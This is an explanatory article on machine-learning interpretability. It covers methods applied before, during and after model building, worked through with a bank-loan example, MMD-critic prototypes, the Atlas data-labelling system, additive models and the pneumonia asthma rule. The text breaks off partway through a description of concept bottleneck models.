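# Interpreting machine-learning models before, during and after they are built, and why interpretability has no precise definition

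## What are the three stages at which a model can be interpreted?

In machine learning, interpretability loosely means how well people can understand what a model does and why. Research on it is extensive and scattered. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) counted more than 20,000 publications from the preceding five years. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) at the International Conference on Machine Learning, grouped the methods by when they are used. Some apply to the data before any model exists, some shape a model while engineers are building it, and the rest examine a model after training.

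Researchers disagree about what "interpretability" means. According to the tutorial's abstract, there is "little consensus" on what interpretable machine learning is or how to measure it. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), for example, uses "interpretability" to mean insight into the data and "explainability" to mean insight into the model.

### Models, parameters and activations

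A machine-learning model is a function that turns inputs into an output. It contains numbers, its parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. Suppose that a bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The inputs, which researchers also call features, might be an applicant's yearly income, her existing debt and the years she has spent in her job. A very simple model weights them and adds them up, with money in thousands:

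score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in job

The three weights are the parameters. An applicant who earns 50, owes 10 and has held her job for 3 years scores 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. If the bank lends to everyone above 1.5, she gets the loan. If she owed 12 instead, her score would be 1.4 and the bank would turn her down. Anyone can check this by hand and see how the extra debt changed the decision.

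Nobody at the bank chose the figure 0.10. It came out of training, in which a program starts with arbitrary parameters, compares the model's outputs for past borrowers with what those borrowers went on to do, and keeps nudging the parameters in the direction that makes the errors smaller. In symbols, for *n* past borrowers with inputs *x*ᵢ and outcomes *y*ᵢ, the program looks for parameters θ that make the average error small:

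(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f*_θ is the model and *L* measures how wrong a single prediction is. This average is the training objective. Anything the bank cares about but leaves out of the objective does not directly affect the parameters.

A deep network comes out of the same procedure and has many more parts. It consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *g*, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero:

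*a* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Activations change with every applicant, while weights stay fixed once training ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a model for images, the first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. The model learns these patterns during training, without a programmer specifying them. Researchers also call these patterns features, so "feature" can mean either an input variable such as income or a pattern of activations that responds to something recognisable.

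### Why a deep network is hard to read

Suppose the bank replaces its three-weight formula with a network that has 20 inputs, two middle layers of 100 units each and one output. This network is tiny by current standards, but it already has 12,301 parameters. The bank can print all of them, along with every activation for any applicant, and its loan officers still won't know why the network rated that applicant a bad risk.

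Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same puzzle in a large network. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and the people who write the code understand it. After training, the network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, explain that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

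Trained networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size. Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding has, at least so far, required a short description, and that some tasks seem not to have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Recognising everyday things is probably more like Go, because much of the necessary knowledge is arbitrary (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them) and can't be reduced to a formula. The argument is based on plausibility, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly.

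Even a small network can be hard to read, though, because its units need not stand for anything a person would recognise. If each unit responded to one recognisable thing, researchers could label the units and read off the computation. Some units do, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by a team at Anthropic and Harvard, reports that they seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A single feature can also extend over several neurons, even in different layers. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) gives the example of "three-armed spiral galaxy" in a network that classifies galaxies.

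The 2022 experiments, on small networks and synthetic data, suggest why. When most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store more features than it has units, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. The researchers call this superposition. If it occurs in the bank's network, a high activation in one unit might reflect long employment or a rural address, and an analyst could tell which only by looking at the activations of other units.

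Tools have improved since 2019. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood".

### Why accuracy is not always enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that accurate predictions are not enough when people cannot fully write down what they want, a problem they call incompleteness. The bank might be satisfied if its network made accurate predictions about past borrowers whose records it had kept out of training. But if the formal statement of the bank's goal leaves something out, training cannot aim at the missing part and a test built on the same statement cannot detect the omission, though a person who can see the model's reasoning might notice it.

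They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can measure that uncertainty and use it in their calculations. A missing goal produces an error of unknown size, which more data will not shrink. Their best example, from Caruana and colleagues, is a set of models that predicted deaths from pneumonia. One of the resulting rules was that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the records was real because doctors considered these patients high-risk and treated them aggressively, so they did better. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma, and a larger sample of the same records would only have confirmed the rule.

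Other goals resist full specification for their own reasons:

- **Safety.** Nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail.
- **Debugging.** People want to know why a system doesn't work, so that they can fix it.
- **Science.** A researcher who wants to learn something new cannot state it in advance.
- **Mismatched objectives.** A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment.
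- **Trade-offs.** Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.
- **Law and ethics.** A fair model for loan approval is Doshi-Velez and Kim's own example: a bank can protect the groups it has thought of and miss a bias that nobody considered. In 2017 they also expected European Union rules to require explanations of certain automated decisions by the following year.

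This is a good argument for wanting explanations, but an explanation can reveal a gap without closing it, and Kim and Doshi-Velez say that interpretability is not safety. Researchers may also no longer need interpretation once they have a formal definition of a goal, as they do for some forms of privacy and fairness, because they can then optimise for it directly.

Sometimes interpretability is not needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They say this may be because mistakes have no significant consequences, or because people have studied the problem and used the system for long enough to trust it. The tutorial adds a case in which an explanation may do harm, because people could use it to game the system. If applicants learned that the bank's model favours people with few open accounts, they could close some the week before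 applying without becoming any more likely to repay.

### Explanations, concepts and faithfulness

In this field, an explanation is whatever a method gives a person to help them understand a model, such as a ranking of the inputs, a rule, a diagram or a similar past case. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition "remains elusive". An explanation need not cover the whole model. The standard in their tutorial is "knowing enough for your downstream tasks", and a loan officer needs to know much less than the engineer who has to repair the network.

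Explanations based on raw inputs are often unhelpful. A doctor, for example, learns little from a list of influential pixels. Kim therefore wants explanations to include "higher-level, human-friendly concepts". A concept is a property that people have a word for, such as "striped" in a picture or "steady earner" in a bank's records, and a model may or may not represent it internally. Barez and colleagues complain that the literature uses neither "concept" nor "feature" consistently.

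Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Suppose that the bank's network gives an applicant a low score chiefly because of her postcode, but the bank's letter tells her the reason was her debts. The letter is clear and gives a plausible reason for a bank to use, but it is wrong about the model, and an official who read it to check for discrimination would find nothing wrong. The case for using explanations to check whether a model meets unwritten goals therefore depends on their being faithful, and a clear explanation may not be. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explainable AI, defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations, and treats faithfulness, or fidelity, as a further property that needs its own evaluation.

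### From the bank's records to a refused applicant

**Before building any model**, the bank can examine what its records contain. It has repayment histories only for people it lent money to, so it has no data on how the applicants it refused would have behaved. Kim and Doshi-Velez place two families of methods at this stage. Visualisation displays the data so that people can spot patterns and gaps. Exploratory data analysis summarises the data, for instance by grouping similar records or by picking out typical examples along with records that don't fit them well.

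**While building a new model**, the bank can ask whether its loan officers will be able to follow the result. The tutorial has five families for this stage:

- Rule-based models reach their output through if-then conditions, as decision trees and rule lists do.
- Per-feature models compute a separate contribution for each input and add the contributions up. The three-weight formula is one.
- Case-based models justify an output by pointing to similar known cases.
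- Sparse models use few inputs and set the weights of the others to zero.
- Monotonic models let the output move in only one direction as a chosen input rises, so that a higher income, for example, can never lower the score.

People may not be able to understand a model even when its form is readable. The presenters had their audience follow decision trees and clap or stomp according to the answer. The first trees had a few questions each, but the last was so large that the presenters asked whether anyone could explain its overall logic or guess which input mattered most. They concluded that no one method fits every case.

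**After building a model**, the bank can ask why its network gave this applicant a low score. That is a local question, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, because it concerns a single decision; a global question would be which patterns the model follows in general. The tutorial lists three families:

- Sensitivity analysis, which includes gradient-based methods, measures how the output responds to changes in the input.
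- Mimic models, or surrogate models, are simple models that engineers train to reproduce a complex model's outputs, so that people can read the simple one.
- Investigation of hidden layers looks at the units between input and output to find what they respond to.

Faithfulness is a pressing worry at this stage because the explanation is separate from the model. Kim and Doshi-Velez warn that a mimic may not behave like the original, and that sensitivity analysis may not be truthful to the model. They illustrate one problem with an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, in which profit is the product of three quantities. Over a year, the quantities rise from 4 to 5, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, so the profit rises from 12 to 40, a gain of 28. Changing one quantity at a time gives gains of 3, 12 and 4, or 19 in total. The missing 9 comes from the quantities rising together, so a list of separate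 contributions leaves it out.

The tutorial's next slide states that the three categories are not mutually exclusive and that the literature listed is not exhaustive. A decision tree, for example, belongs to the building stage if the bank uses it to make lending decisions, but to the stage after building if the bank trains it to imitate a network it already has. The tutorial also presents typical examples both as a way to explore data and as a component of a model that sorts cases into groups. Other writers divide the stages differently. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* merges everything before and during training into a single "pre-hoc" stage.

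## What can be learned before a model is built?

The bank has its repayment records before it trains a model, and faults in those records can end up in the model. In the lecture slides *Data Visualization for Machine Learning*, Viégas (2019) advises engineers to "debug your data before debugging your model".

Exploratory data analysis means examining data before committing to a model of it. The statistician John Tukey, whose 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis* made the practice well known, compared it to detective work. In the *NIST/SEMATECH e-Handbook of Statistical Methods*, Heckert and Filliben say its aims include finding structure, detecting outliers and anomalies, and testing the assumptions that a later model will rely on. Most of the techniques are graphical, because a summary number can hide a problem that is obvious in a chart. Suppose the average income in the bank's records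 is 46,000. A chart of all the incomes might show a spike at zero, because clerks left the box blank for 8% of borrowers and the software stored a zero. The average among the other 92% is 50,000. A model trained on the raw records would treat the borrowers with blank entries as people with no income who often repaid their loans.

### Gaps, duplicates, wrong labels and misleading correlations

Gaps in a large dataset can be hard to notice. Quick, Draw!, a collection of doodles from an online game, contains more than 115,000 drawings of shoes. Google Research's *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* reports that most of them showed one style, similar to a sneaker, and that a neural network trained on the drawings learned to recognise only that style as a shoe. Anyone who had compared the drawings before training could have predicted this.

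Duplicates mainly distort testing. If a borrower appears twice in the bank's records, one copy may end up in the training data and the other in the test data. The bank is then partly testing its model on records used to train it, so the measured accuracy will be too high.

Wrong labels are harder to find by looking, since each one is a single bad record among thousands of good ones. Google Research's *Facets*, which introduces a tool for browsing datasets, gives the example of a picture of a frog that was labelled "cat". The engineers found the error by sorting the pictures according to the predictions of a trained model, which had correctly classified this one as a frog, so the check came after a model had been built.

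Misleading correlations are the most dangerous of the four, and data analysis alone often can't identify them. A simple table of the pneumonia records would have shown, before anyone trained a model, that patients with asthma died less often, but only someone who knew how the hospital treated those patients could have explained why.

### How MMD-critic picks typical and untypical examples

A million records are too many to read one at a time, so one solution is to look at a few typical ones, called prototypes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone are rarely sufficient, because people also need to see examples of what the prototypes leave out, which they call criticisms. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both.

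It starts with a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that measures how similar two records are. A common choice gives 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For *n* records *x*ᵢ and a set *S* of *m* prototypes, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how badly the prototypes represent the records:

MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σᵢ Σ_{s∈S} *k*(*x*ᵢ, *s*) + (1/*m*²) Σ_{s∈S} Σ_{t∈S} *k*(*s*, *t*)

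The first term is the average similarity among all the records, which does not depend on the prototypes. The second lowers the total when prototypes resemble many records, and the third raises it when prototypes resemble each other. At each step, MMD-critic adds as a prototype the record that lowers the total most.

It then looks for places where the prototypes misrepresent the data, using the witness function:

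*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ_{s∈S} *k*(*x*, *s*)

The witness function *f* at a record *x* is the average similarity of *x* to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means that the data are denser around *x* than the prototypes are, and a large negative value means the reverse. The criticisms are the records, other than the prototypes, where *f* is furthest from zero. An extra term in the selection keeps them from all being alike. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* had already described using the witness function to find where a finished statistical model most misrepresents its training data, and MMD-critic uses it with the prototypes in place of the model.

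Suppose the data consist of four records, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the kernel exp(−(*x* − *y*)²) measures the similarity between two records *x* and *y*. The similarity between 1 and 2 is then e⁻¹, or about 0.37, while the similarity between 10 and any of the others is practically zero.

| Record | Mean similarity to the data | MMD² if it is the only prototype | Witness value when 2 is the prototype |
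|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The best single prototype is 2 because it has the highest mean similarity and so the lowest MMD². (The average of the four numbers is 4, which is not one of the records.) Excluding 2, the witness value is furthest from zero at 10, so 10 becomes the criticism.

The result depends on how many prototypes the analyst asks for. With two prototypes, MMD-critic would choose the values 2 and then 10, which lowers MMD² to 0.16. The criticism would then be 1 or 3, each with a witness value of 0.16, though neither looks unusual. A criticism is therefore only a data point that the chosen prototypes represent poorly, and the analyst still has to find out whether it is an error, a rare case or nothing of interest.

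Adding prototypes one at a time is fast but may miss the best set. Under certain conditions, the researchers can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best achievable score. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides of the same title prepared for a journal club, sets out the conditions and asks what happens when the number of records, *n*, is very large. One condition limits how similar any two different records may be, and the limit shrinks roughly as 1/*n*³, to about one billionth for 1,000 records. If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, though the method may still work well.

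In a test on photographs of two dog breeds, MMD-critic's criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. The similarities between photographs were computed using a neural network that other researchers had already trained to recognise images. The bank can therefore run MMD-critic before building its own model, but for pictures the results depend on which images the earlier network represents as similar.

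Kim and colleagues also tested whether the examples help people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and participants had to assign a new picture to one of the groups. Four people took part, and each answered 21 questions, the first three of them for practice. Jitkrittum reproduces the results:

| What participants saw | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
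|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 |
| Random sample of the same size | 55% (38) | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 |

Participants did worse with all the images than with a few well-chosen ones, which is the best evidence for prototypes in these results. The evidence for criticisms is weaker, because they raised accuracy by 12.5 points but made people about a third slower, and with four participants and deviations this large, the gain could easily be chance. The researchers called it a pilot study and planned a larger one.

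### Documenting and searching the text behind a language model

Some facts about a dataset are not in its records, such as the absence of refused applicants from the bank's files. Documentation supplies these facts by stating where the data came from, who collected the data and how, and what was left out. For a language model, which learns from enormous quantities of text, documentation usually begins with a list of sources. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, academic writing, mathematics, computer code, and questions with answers, and names the public collections used.

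Engineers can learn little about what the text discusses from a list of its sources. They can count how often an exact phrase occurs, but a search for "missing dog" will not find a notice about a lost spaniel. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built Atlas, a system that labels text by topic and style. They used the labels to train their own language model, Steerling-8B. All the figures for Atlas below are the company's own.

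Atlas works in three steps:

1. **Tagging.** The team sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long. An existing language model then gave each chunk about 10 to 15 short tags. Working on chunks keeps different subjects apart: in a document about Pokémon, one chunk received tags about game mechanics and another received tags about an animated series. This produced roughly 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
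2. **Merging.** Software grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Together with about 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and AI alignment, the final vocabulary has 33,732 entries.
3. **Labelling.** The team trained a much smaller model to assign these labels and ran it on 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

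The library shows roughly which subjects the training text covers. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and social science for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. These percentages may differ from each subject's share of the text, because a single common concept may cover more text than a thousand rare ones. Madsen and colleagues say the distribution reflects the training text rather than an editorial choice. But they balanced their sample across five categories, including mathematics, which could have raised the share of science.

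Missing labels are also hard to interpret. The small model learned from examples of concepts present in a chunk, and nobody marked concepts as absent. If few chunks carry a label, the subject may be rare or the model may be failing to detect it.

Atlas also stores a numerical summary of every chunk, so that engineers can search the whole collection by meaning. Guide Labs built this index mainly to find training text related to a model's output. The compressed index takes up about 808 gigabytes. In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index, the search returned the original chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression did little damage, but finding a chunk from its own summary is easier than finding everything relevant to a new question.

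### How people checked the Atlas labels

Most of the checking was automatic. A language model rated how well each label fitted its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team counted 2 or more as a success, although the instructions defined 2 as a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. The merged concepts averaged 3.50. The small model's labels, the ones attached to the 1.5 trillion tokens, averaged 2.94 on text held back from its training.

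The judge was the same language model that had written the tags and named the concepts, so it may overlook its own mistakes. People rated tags and concepts on samples of 50 chunks and scored them about 0.4 points higher than the judge did, which is some reassurance. Madsen and colleagues report only the automatic scores for the small model's labels.

They ran a separate human study to find out whether the names mean anything to people, because a language model can produce a fluent name for a meaningless cluster. For each concept they listed the words with the highest lift, which is a word's frequency in chunks with that concept divided by its frequency in all chunks:

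lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*)

If "collateral" makes up one word in 500 in chunks about secured lending and one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine people named 100 concepts after seeing only these word lists. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of their 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from other, similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them, so the raters were not approving every plausible name.

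This is decent evidence that the language model names word lists at least as well as people do. Its advantage was smallest for the least coherent lists (0.22 points, against more than 0.5 for the others), which counts against the raters just rewarding fluent wording. But the raters never saw the passages, so the study can't show that Atlas attached the names to the right text. The second phase covered only about 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues accept that users may need to audit individual concepts or fields.

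### Is studying data a way of interpreting a model?

In *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) rank methods on a three-rung ladder by how much each explains about a model. They argue that methods applied to data can never get past the lowest rung, because they are "unaware of the inner mechanisms of the model".

The objection is strong because different models can fit the same data equally well. Suppose that in the bank's records every borrower who earned more than 40 lived north of the river, and everyone else lived south of it. One model approves people who earn more than 40, and another approves people who live in the north. Both make the same decision for every past borrower, so no test on the old records can distinguish them. But if an applicant earns 60 and lives in the south, the first model approves the loan and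 the second rejects it. By studying the records carefully, the bank could learn that income and address coincide, but not which of them its model uses.

Still, data limit what a model can learn. The drawing network could not have learned about boots from pictures of sneakers, and anyone could have known that without inspecting the network. Neto and colleagues accept that studying the data helps detect biases and gives people more confidence in later decisions and explanations.

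However, a model may be able to use information that its list of inputs doesn't name. Neto and colleagues point out that biometric data, such as photographs of faces, can implicitly contain information about gender, age, ethnicity and health that is hard to remove. Similarly, a bank that deletes addresses may keep the name of the branch where each customer applied, and a model could learn to use that instead.

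Studying the data is most useful when the bank can act on what it finds. Once it has noticed that income and address coincide, it could look for records of well-paid borrowers in the south and poorly paid ones in the north. With enough of these records, one of the two models would fit better than the other, and training would tend to favour it. If no such records exist, the bank has to restrict what the model can use or examine the model after training.

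## How can a model be built to be understandable?

Engineers can restrict a model's form before training it so that people can follow how it reaches an output. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls this model-based interpretability, though it is also commonly called intrinsic or inherent interpretability. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) requires that the parts people read lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them directly changes the output. The bank's three-weight formula meets this requirement because a clerk who alters the weight on debt alters applicants' scores. A written summary of a network does not, because rewriting the summary would not change the network's decisions.

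Every restriction also rules out patterns that the model might otherwise have learned, which may or may not cost accuracy.

### Rule lists and decision trees

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and each answer leads to another question or to an output. A rule list puts its conditions in order, and the first one that applies settles the case. The bank's list might be:

1. If debt is more than half of income, refuse.
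2. Otherwise, if the applicant has held her job for at least two years, approve.
3. Otherwise, if income is above 60, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant who earns 50, owes 10 and has held her job for three years gets her loan under rule 2. The order of the rules matters because rule 3 applies only to people with modest debts who started their jobs recently.

A decision tree or rule list treats everyone who meets the same conditions alike, and its output jumps at each threshold. An applicant one day short of two years in her job may be refused, while a colleague who has reached two years is accepted. Approximating a smooth relationship therefore takes many thresholds, and the tree or list grows until few people can follow it.

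Some rule-based models apply their rules in no fixed order, which makes them harder to check. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. One method learned rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is 60 or less, predict death". It generated 738 rules, and a second program selected between 90 and 427 of them for each finished model. When rules that applied to the same patient disagreed, the software added up the strengths of the rules on each side. If no rule applied, it predicted death, because wrongly predicting death was a less serious mistake than wrongly predicting survival. Each rule is easy to read, but to check a single prediction, a doctor would have had to find every matching rule among about 200.

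### Linear and additive models

In the bank's linear formula, each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.10, whether the applicant already owes 5 or 500. A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each input its own curve instead:

F(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here f₀ is a constant and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the amount that input *i* adds or subtracts. The curve for debt could stay flat up to 10 and then fall steeply. An analyst can plot it and see exactly how much any level of debt contributes.

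What a GAM cannot express is one input changing the effect of another. If an applicant's debt rises from 10 to 20, her score changes by the same amount whether she earns 20 or 200. Lou and colleagues relaxed this in 2013 with a model called GA²M, which adds terms for pairs of inputs:

F(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ_{i<j} fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

People can still read a term that combines two inputs, because it fits on a heat map with one input along each axis. The training procedure first fits a curve for each input, then ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps only the best few. With 46 inputs, there are 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible triples, but a triple doesn't fit on a flat heat map.

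The curves can come from splines (smooth curves joined end to end), many small decision trees, or small neural networks. Gao and colleagues describe designs in which each input or pair of inputs has its own small network. Each network takes only one or two inputs, so a plot of its output shows everything it does, and nobody needs to understand its weights.

### The asthma rule

The models that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia came from the mid-1990s Cost-Effective HealthCare project. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients doctors could safely treat at home. They measured accuracy partly by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset neural networks reached 0.86, while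 logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, reached 0.77.

A rule-learning program in the same project then produced the asthma rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from AAAS, the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and this aggressive treatment explained the pattern. Caruana (2017), in keynote slides, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

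The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. The team used logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight from negative to zero or to a positive number.

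Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on the 14,199 records that Cooper and colleagues had used. The model had 46 single-input terms and 10 pairs. Each term adds to a risk score *F*, which the model turns into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*F*))

A baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 90 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to roughly 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to roughly 30% or more if the remaining terms add up to zero.

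Anyone looking at the graph of the asthma term could see that it was negative. The graphs also showed problems that the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues again suspected that early or aggressive treatment was the reason. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, which led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

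An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term does not shift the average score, because the training procedure centres every term on zero. It also works better than removing asthma from the records and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without an input changes the other graphs, because inputs are correlated, so a term such as wheezing could absorb part of the asthma effect. Even the edited model may keep some of the effect, since the count of a patient's diseases includes asthma.

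Testing on the old records cannot confirm that the repair is right. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model scores better on a test set if it predicts that asthma lowers risk. He considers the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to predict what will happen to patients under ordinary care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs the edited version, and the size of the correction has to come from medical knowledge.

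The GA²M did not pay for its readability with accuracy here. These are the AUCs that Caruana and colleagues report for pneumonia and for a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
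| LogitBoost (many trees added in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences on pneumonia are small, and the table includes no neural network. On these records, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the GA²M. Cooper and colleagues had found even smaller differences between their eight methods. Among the patients each model predicted would survive, the proportion who died differed by no more than one percentage point between models.

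The readmission model is much harder to read as a whole because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each one raised a particular patient's predicted risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the largest contributions came from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. The model adds up these same contributions to make its prediction, so the explanation is faithful. But the researchers showed only the top six terms for each patient and acknowledged that six terms cannot fully explain a prediction.

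### Sparse and monotonic models

Sparsity deals with the number of terms directly. A common technique adds a penalty to the training objective, so that the program minimises

average error + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

where the *w*ⱼ are the model's weights. A weight now has to reduce the error by enough to justify its size, and as λ grows, more weights become exactly zero. The bank might start with 20 inputs and end with four.

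The four factors that remain may not be the ones a loan officer would choose. If income and address coincide in the records, the penalty favors keeping only one of them, which may be the address. Kim and Doshi-Velez also warn that sometimes factors make sense only as a group. Medical records, for example, may contain separate codes for many forms of epilepsy. Deleting most of the codes would make a model sparse, but a doctor would rather see "epilepsy". In 2015, Doshi-Velez and colleagues built a model that uses a tree of diseases to find such broader entries and describes groups of patients by a few of them.

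A monotonic model restricts the direction of an effect. For example, it can ensure that a higher income never lowers the score. In a neural network, engineers can guarantee this by forbidding negative weights on every path from income to the output, provided that each unit's output never falls when the weighted sum of its inputs rises. This does not limit the size of the effect, so an extra thousand of income might still change the score by almost nothing or by far too much.

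A hospital could have used the same device to prevent the asthma rule, by requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk. In an additive model, training would then probably have set the asthma term to zero, because the records link asthma to lower risk. But someone would have had to suspect the problem beforehand, and nobody did until they read the rule.

### Models that reason from similar cases

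The simplest case-based model is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the *K* past cases most similar to a new one and predicts from their outcomes. If four of a loan applicant's five nearest neighbours repaid, the model predicts that she will too, and the bank can show her loan officer the five files behind that prediction.

Five neighbours are easy to inspect but give crude estimates, because the only possible probabilities are multiples of 20%. When Cooper and colleagues tried values of *K* from 10 to 800 on the pneumonia data, 400 worked best. No doctor would read 400 files to understand one prediction, and reading them would not show why they counted as similar, because similarity depended on a distance calculated from 63 variables.

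Prototype models use a few typical cases to represent whole groups, so people have less to read. The Bayesian Case Model, which Kim, Rudin and Shah published in 2014, sorts cases into groups while choosing a real case to represent each group and the features that define it. When applied to recipes, it represented one group with a basic crêpe and selected flour and egg as the defining ingredients. A later interactive version lets users promote or demote prototypes and select the defining features. Kim and Doshi-Velez warn that a group may contain no representative example and that people may overgeneralise from the one they see. For example, a loan officer who is shown a teacher with a small mortgage as a typical good borrower may conclude that the model favours teachers.

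### Putting named concepts inside a network

Most of these methods need inputs that mean something on their own, which single pixels do not. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a deep network handle the pixels but force it to express what it finds as named concepts. The model has two parts:

- *g* maps the input *x* to scores for *k* concepts: ĉ = *g*(*x*).
- *f* maps those scores to the output: ŷ = *f*(ĉ).

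The output depends on the image only through the concept scores, hence the name "bottleneck". Training requires examples in which people have marked the true concepts *c* as well as the true outcome *y*. One loss, *L*_C, measures errors in the concepts, and another, *L*_Y, measures errors in the final output. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- **Independent training** fits *g* to the true concepts and fits *f* separately, using the true concepts as its inputs.
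- **Sequential training** fits *g* first, then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces.
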